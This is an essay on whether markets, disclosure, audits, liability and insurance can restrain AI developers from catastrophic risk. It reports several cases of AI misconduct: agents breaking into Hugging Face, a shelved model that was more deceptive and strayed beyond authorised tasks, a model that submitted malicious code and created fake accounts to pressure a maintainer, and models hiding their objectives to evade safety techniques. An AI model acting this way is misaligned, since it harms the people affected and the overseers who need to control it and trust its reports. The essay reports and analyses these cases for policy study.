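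Customers had not reacted, but California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The lawsuit alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

### A boycott of the whole industry

On 9 September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, called for a public boycott of generative AI. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) starts with what AI developers admit. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, had just written that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and that the company did not yet have a plan for making superhuman AI safe.

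Marcus fears catastrophes such as engineered diseases, wars that AI-made disinformation starts or worsens, and attacks on vital infrastructure, though he does not expect extinction. He wants developers to stop building AI they cannot trust, or at least stop deploying it, until they can make it reliable. He would prefer governments to impose this but has lost faith that they will, so he describes a boycott as a last resort. He proposes a deal with China to answer the objection that it would carry on regardless.

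There is no sign that any developer lost a measurable number of customers because of Marcus's call, which was much harder to follow than QuitGPT's. People who gave up ChatGPT over the Pentagon contract could switch to Claude the same day, and QuitGPT recommended several replacements. Following Marcus means doing without the technology, perhaps while colleagues and competitors keep using it.

A boycott of a whole industry also gives each company less reason to respond. OpenAI was able to answer its critics in March by amending a clause. But a developer that met Marcus's demand to stop deploying new models would lose sales at once, and it would still be boycotted until the others stopped too.

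### Why OpenAI shelved a model

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developer and users intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

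Release decisions are among a developer's most important safety practices. The evidence that market punishment caused this one is weak, even though it came two months after the break-in. OpenAI had suffered no visible loss, no customer is known to have set a condition, and Jain gave the test results as the reason.

The test results could have given OpenAI enough reason to act on commercial grounds alone. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files wants the agent to stay within its instructions and report honestly on what it has done. A model that does neither is a poor product, even if nobody outside the company hears of the danger. OpenAI may also have feared losing customers if the model misbehaved after release. That fear would be a response to the threat of future market punishment, which is real but leaves little evidence.

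OpenAI also had legal and political reasons for caution. Well before California sued, it could expect legal trouble over the Hugging Face incident, and a second serious incident so soon afterward would have been much harder to defend in court. It was also a bad time to release a model that had failed OpenAI's own tests, because the White House was about to announce voluntary safety commitments with the leading developers. That announcement came on 29 September, a day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra.

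The decision mostly delayed OpenAI, which released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reports that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases, which suggests that the caution went beyond a single model. A better test of that caution will come when a rival is ahead and OpenAI has another model that narrowly fails.

### Investors and Anthropic's debut

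Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion. Buyers had been warned of the risks. The prospectus listed human extinction among them, and in October Anthropic had published an assessment of a test that went wrong, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

In that test, in July, the model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute, which had given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against hacking, reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

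Such disclosures did not stop investors from putting a very large sum into the offering. Nobody knows what investors would have paid without them, so we can't conclude that the disclosures cost Anthropic nothing. An ordinary event study could not settle this, because Anthropic's shares had no earlier prices. AI companies' shares fell broadly that month, so a fall in Anthropic's price after the debut would not by itself have shown that investors were reacting to its safety.

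Investors had treated xAI in much the same way. SpaceX, which owned xAI by then, sold shares to the public in June, five months after governments on three continents had opened investigations into xAI's chatbot, Grok, or blocked it. But the buyers were paying for much more than Grok.

Anthropic's candour may have given it some protection from later shareholder lawsuits. Claude's attack on a real project was public knowledge by November, so if a similar incident lowers its share price, investors who bought shares then will find it hard to argue that Anthropic misled them about the risk.

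## Could market punishment restrain AI developers from catastrophic risks?

Market punishment gives AI developers a good reason to prevent failures that their customers would notice, but a much weaker one to prevent a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a powerful AI system that escapes human control. Most of the victims would be people who do no business with the company, buyers cannot see some of the worst dangers, and a company can lose no more than it is worth. Caution also costs money, and in 2026 the US military punished Anthropic for keeping safety limits. Disclosure, audits, liability and insurance could each strengthen the incentive, but none yet covers the largest risks.

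### The case that markets will reward safety

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told *WIRED* in December 2025 that the market would reward safe AI. She argued that no customer asks for a less safe product, and compared Anthropic publishing its models' failures to a carmaker releasing crash-test results. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, hopes for a "race to the top", in which one developer wins business with safer models and rivals have to follow.

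A company that lets an AI agent pay invoices or change its software needs the agent to follow instructions and report honestly. Some of the methods that make a model dependable at work probably also make it easier to control in general, so a developer that earns money from reliability may prevent some catastrophes as a by-product. The overlap is only partial, because a model can also be reliable for a customer who wants to design a virus.

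A developer could also lose its customers after a visible accident, before anything worse happened. Nuclear power offers a precedent. In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, American reactor operators founded a joint institute to inspect one another's plants. Federal regulators were also pressing them, but the operators had learned that one company's accident could ruin the whole industry.

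Listed companies must also tell investors about their risks. Anthropic's prospectus devotes 69,800 words to them, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Investors who read these warnings can refuse to buy shares or pay less for them.

There is little evidence so far that market punishment could restrain AI developers from catastrophic risks. OpenAI lost no visible business after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). If customers reliably paid more for safety, extra testing would be an advantage.

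### The most a developer can lose

Most people harmed by a pandemic or a power grid failure would have no contract with the developer responsible. Karpoff found that companies lose little reputation when they harm people they don't do business with, although a catastrophe would frighten customers far more than the pollution he studied. Even if every customer and investor left, the developer could lose no more than its total value.

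Suppose that a developer is worth $1.5 trillion. That was roughly Anthropic's value at its offer price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). A new safeguard would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by one in a thousand. For the owners, the safeguard is worth at most

reduction in probability × the smaller of (damage, value of the company)

| Damage from the catastrophe | Value of the safeguard to society | Greatest value to the owners |
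|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $30 trillion | $30 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $100 trillion | $100 billion | $1.5 billion |

Damage of $30 trillion is about what the US economy produces in a year. If the safeguard costs $5 billion, society gains $30 billion, six times the cost. But the owners lose at least $3.5 billion by adopting it, because their financial incentive is at most $1.5 billion, a twentieth of the benefit to society.

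This example assumes that a catastrophe would wipe out the company, which is the harshest punishment the market could impose on its owners. If the share price instead fell by a fifth, as Roblox's did, the safeguard would be worth only $300 million to them. The safeguard also would not protect them from a careless rival, whose catastrophe might turn customers and governments against the whole industry.

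Legal economist Steven Shavell described the same gap in liability law in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A party that cannot pay for all the harm it might do takes too little care, because it ignores the harm it couldn't pay for.

A safeguard can be worth more to a company's owners when the share price is higher. When Anthropic's shares began trading, they opened 34% above the offer price and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). At that valuation, the safeguard would be worth up to $2 billion to the owners. But investors pay such prices because they expect more capable models, which could also do more damage.

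Market punishment also comes only after the harm, and a catastrophe that killed all of a developer's customers would leave none to impose it. It can prevent a catastrophe only if managers foresee the punishment, and they have no example of a frontier developer that lost its business this way.

Some investors have more at stake than their AI shares. A pension fund that owns a small part of every large company would lose heavily in a catastrophe, so it has a financial reason to want the $5 billion safeguard. But founders control most of the frontier developers and can outvote such funds. Concern for their own lives and families may well restrain founders more than the share price does, but only if they take the danger seriously, and that motive doesn't come from markets.

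### Dangers that customers cannot see

Customers can test the models they buy, but they cannot see how the developer trained them or what a more capable model is doing inside the company before release. The Hugging Face attack, for example, began in a test that no customer could see.

Anthropic's prospectus describes how such a danger could grow. The company's models write much of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. According to passages Nolan quotes, a model that pursued the wrong goals in this work could weaken the company's systems or affect the training of later models. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline".

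A more basic reason than slow news that reputation fails here is that customers may be unable to judge an AI model's safety by using it. The buyers Klein and Leffler describe learn a product's quality through use, but a model that hides its aims could give years of good service, just as a safe one would. The developer may not know whether the model is safe either.

Even a very large buyer can have trouble inspecting an AI model. At a court hearing about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Judge Neomi Rao called Anthropic's model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A buyer that cannot inspect a product has to decide whether to trust the seller, and its reasons may have little to do with safety.

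### What caution costs

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned more than 80% of its revenue, or more than $13 billion, from model versions less than six months old. Customers move quickly to the newest model, and if Anthropic doesn't have one, a rival probably will.

That figure overstates the cost of a delay, because many customers would have kept using an older version of Claude. But losing even a tenth of one quarter's revenue would cost Anthropic $1.7 billion, which is more than the most the safeguard could be worth to the owners at the offer price. A long pause would be even harder to afford, because Anthropic signed its computing contracts expecting its sales to keep growing.

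Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow frontier model development on its own. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry. He also reads its central plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. The plan relies on internal use of AI, which customers cannot observe.

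He thinks Anthropic is understating how much it would give up for safety so that it sounds like a normal company to investors. OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, though it had a replacement on sale within two months. These are reasons to think developers will accept some delay, but nobody has yet seen a developer hold back its best model for a year while a rival sold a better one.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

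Buyers sometimes want fewer safety restrictions. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the largest dispute of this kind began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

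On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military.

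If the Pentagon had just bought another model, this would have been ordinary market punishment for too much caution. The orders to other agencies and contractors went further because they used the power of the state. The government later narrowed its position in court, saying contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley.

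Private customers reacted too. More than a hundred companies contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner replaced Claude with a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. No developer has reported a threat to its revenue on that scale from customers who thought it careless.

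The government mainly argued that a private company should not decide how the military uses its tools. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, pointed out that Anthropic could change a model's behaviour and cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael feared that the software might stop working when soldiers needed it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

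Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. It said it had no back door or remote "kill switch" and could enforce its limits only through the contract. It had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It argued that the government was retaliating for its public statements on AI safety and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

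The courts have disagreed, partly because they were applying different laws:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 March | The California court temporarily blocks the measures |
| 27 August | The same court rules that they were unlawful retaliation |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds a separate designation under a 2018 law, by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

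The California court thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security only days before calling it a risk, and the Pentagon kept negotiating with it afterwards. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but found that the company shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version.

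Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic similarly argues in its petition that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

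By September, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). A presidential memo in June also required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling or modifying a model that the military depends on. A developer that found a dangerous flaw in such a model might therefore need permission to fix it.

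Anthropic has kept its two limits, and its total revenue has still grown enormously. It could keep them because it has many other customers and its founders control the votes. A smaller developer that relied on military contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

### Disclosure and incident reports

If buyers and investors cannot see a danger, a law can require the developer to reveal it. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, offers some evidence that this helps. They compared American states before and after each passed a law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches, and estimated that the laws cut identity theft from breaches by 6.1%. The effect is small, and part of it may come from victims protecting themselves.

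California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries cover dangers that customers can't see, but the law keeps them confidential, so officials can act on them but the market can't.

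A prospectus is public, but its purpose is to inform investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic says little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus written for the public. That would inform outsiders, but it would not give them any business to withdraw from the company.

The main objection to incident reports is that they can put honest developers at a disadvantage. A developer that tests its models thoroughly will find more problems than one that hardly tests. If customers treat each report as a sign of carelessness, the developer that tests less gains business. Reports are therefore much more useful when an independent party has checked how thoroughly each company tested.

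### Outside auditors

Outside auditors could check things that customers can't see. METR, for example, worked out how OpenAI's agents had communicated before the Hugging Face attack.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the arrangement as self-regulation.

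In December the companies agreed to dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| What each company will do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a schedule for introducing technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
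| Bring basic internal standards for those safeguards into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The standards are internal and are due a month after the auditors start, so an auditor may check a company against rules the company wrote for itself.

The auditor also has a reason to please the company that pays it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on this problem with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For randomly chosen plants, the researchers instead assigned the auditor, paid it from a central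 fund and had others repeat some of its measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

Each developer under the AI accord hires its own auditor, as plants did in the system that failed in Gujarat. The remedy used there would only partly work for AI. A second inspector can repeat a chimney reading, but experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model hides its aims. The plants also cut their pollution under a legal limit that a regulator could enforce, and the accord has nothing comparable.

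### Liability

Liability is the remedy that most directly addresses harm to outsiders, because someone who has never used a company's product can still sue the company for negligence. California's case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack may help show how far this liability extends.

Developers have already accepted some liability by contract. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, or promises to cover another party's losses without limit. Such promises to customers make the developer bear more of the cost of a failure, but they give the customers less reason to check for one. They also don't cover people outside the contract.

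Liability has the same limit as market punishment, because a court cannot collect more than the company has. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). After a smaller accident that could have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the company risked causing.

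In the earlier example, $28.5 trillion of the damage from a $30 trillion catastrophe would go uncollected. If one in a thousand accidents of a certain kind would turn into that catastrophe, the court would add a thousandth of the uncollected amount, $28.5 billion, to the damages for each of the others. The developer could pay that, so its owners would have a reason to buy the $5 billion safeguard.

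The proposed charge depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure. If the true figure were one in a million, the right charge would be only $28.5 million, and nobody can reliably tell a judge which figure is correct. Courts might also be reluctant to impose charges of billions of dollars for something that never happened. The proposal also works only if warning accidents come first.

### Insurance

Insurers charge for a risk before any harm occurs, so they can avoid the delay that weakens market punishment and lawsuits. They can also inspect customers and refuse to cover careless ones, as American steam boiler insurers have done since the 1860s, when boilers often exploded. If AI developers had to buy enough insurance, the safer ones would pay lower premiums every year.

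Insurers have instead begun to withdraw coverage for AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims involving AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for the industry, introduced clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. One reason is that a single fault in a widely used model could hurt thousands of businesses at once, whereas fires and car crashes mostly happen separately.

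The exclusions could still improve safety a little, because a company that loses its insurance cover for AI has to bear the risk itself and may choose its supplier more carefully. But it would be trying to avoid its own losses rather than losses to people outside the company.

Anthropic warns that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, and that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe, according to Zeballos-Roig in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”* (Sellers, 2026) takes its title from the description given by Liberty's head of cyber insurance. Anthropic has an interest in warning investors about every gap, but past insurance losses support its doubt about the industry's capacity. Natural disasters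 cost insurers about $140 billion worldwide in 2024, and a $30 trillion catastrophe would cost more than 200 times as much.

American nuclear operators insure against part of such a risk. The law requires each reactor site to carry $500 million of private insurance, and after a serious accident all the operators must contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. This gives each operator a financial interest in the safety of the others. Above that total, the law limits what the operators owe, so the public carries the largest risks. A similar scheme for AI would encourage developers to prevent moderate accidents, but it would do little about the catastrophes in the bottom rows of the earlier example.

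### Why developers cannot simply agree to slow down

If all the frontier developers agreed to delay their next models by six months, none would lose customers to the others, so caution would cost each of them far less. A developer that stayed out of the agreement could still gain customers, but an agreement among most of them would remove much of the commercial pressure that Anthropic describes.

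Such an agreement could break antitrust law. When competitors jointly hold back a product, whatever their motive, customers get less than competition would have given them. An association of US engineers once banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, holding that the association could not justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

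On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press. To win, the subscribers must prove an actual agreement, since rivals may lawfully hold and express the same opinion. But the suit may discourage executives from discussing release dates with each other, much as legal action against advertisers has discouraged joint boycotts.

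Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work could go ahead without one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because a waiver could also give a few very large companies cover to keep prices high or shut out a newcomer.

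Developers can usually share information about dangerous flaws and help write common tests without an antitrust waiver, provided that each decides for itself when to release its models. Agreeing to delay releases is much legally riskier. If Congress required the delay, the companies would need no agreement with one another. They may also lobby for such a law together, because American antitrust law generally protects joint requests to the government.
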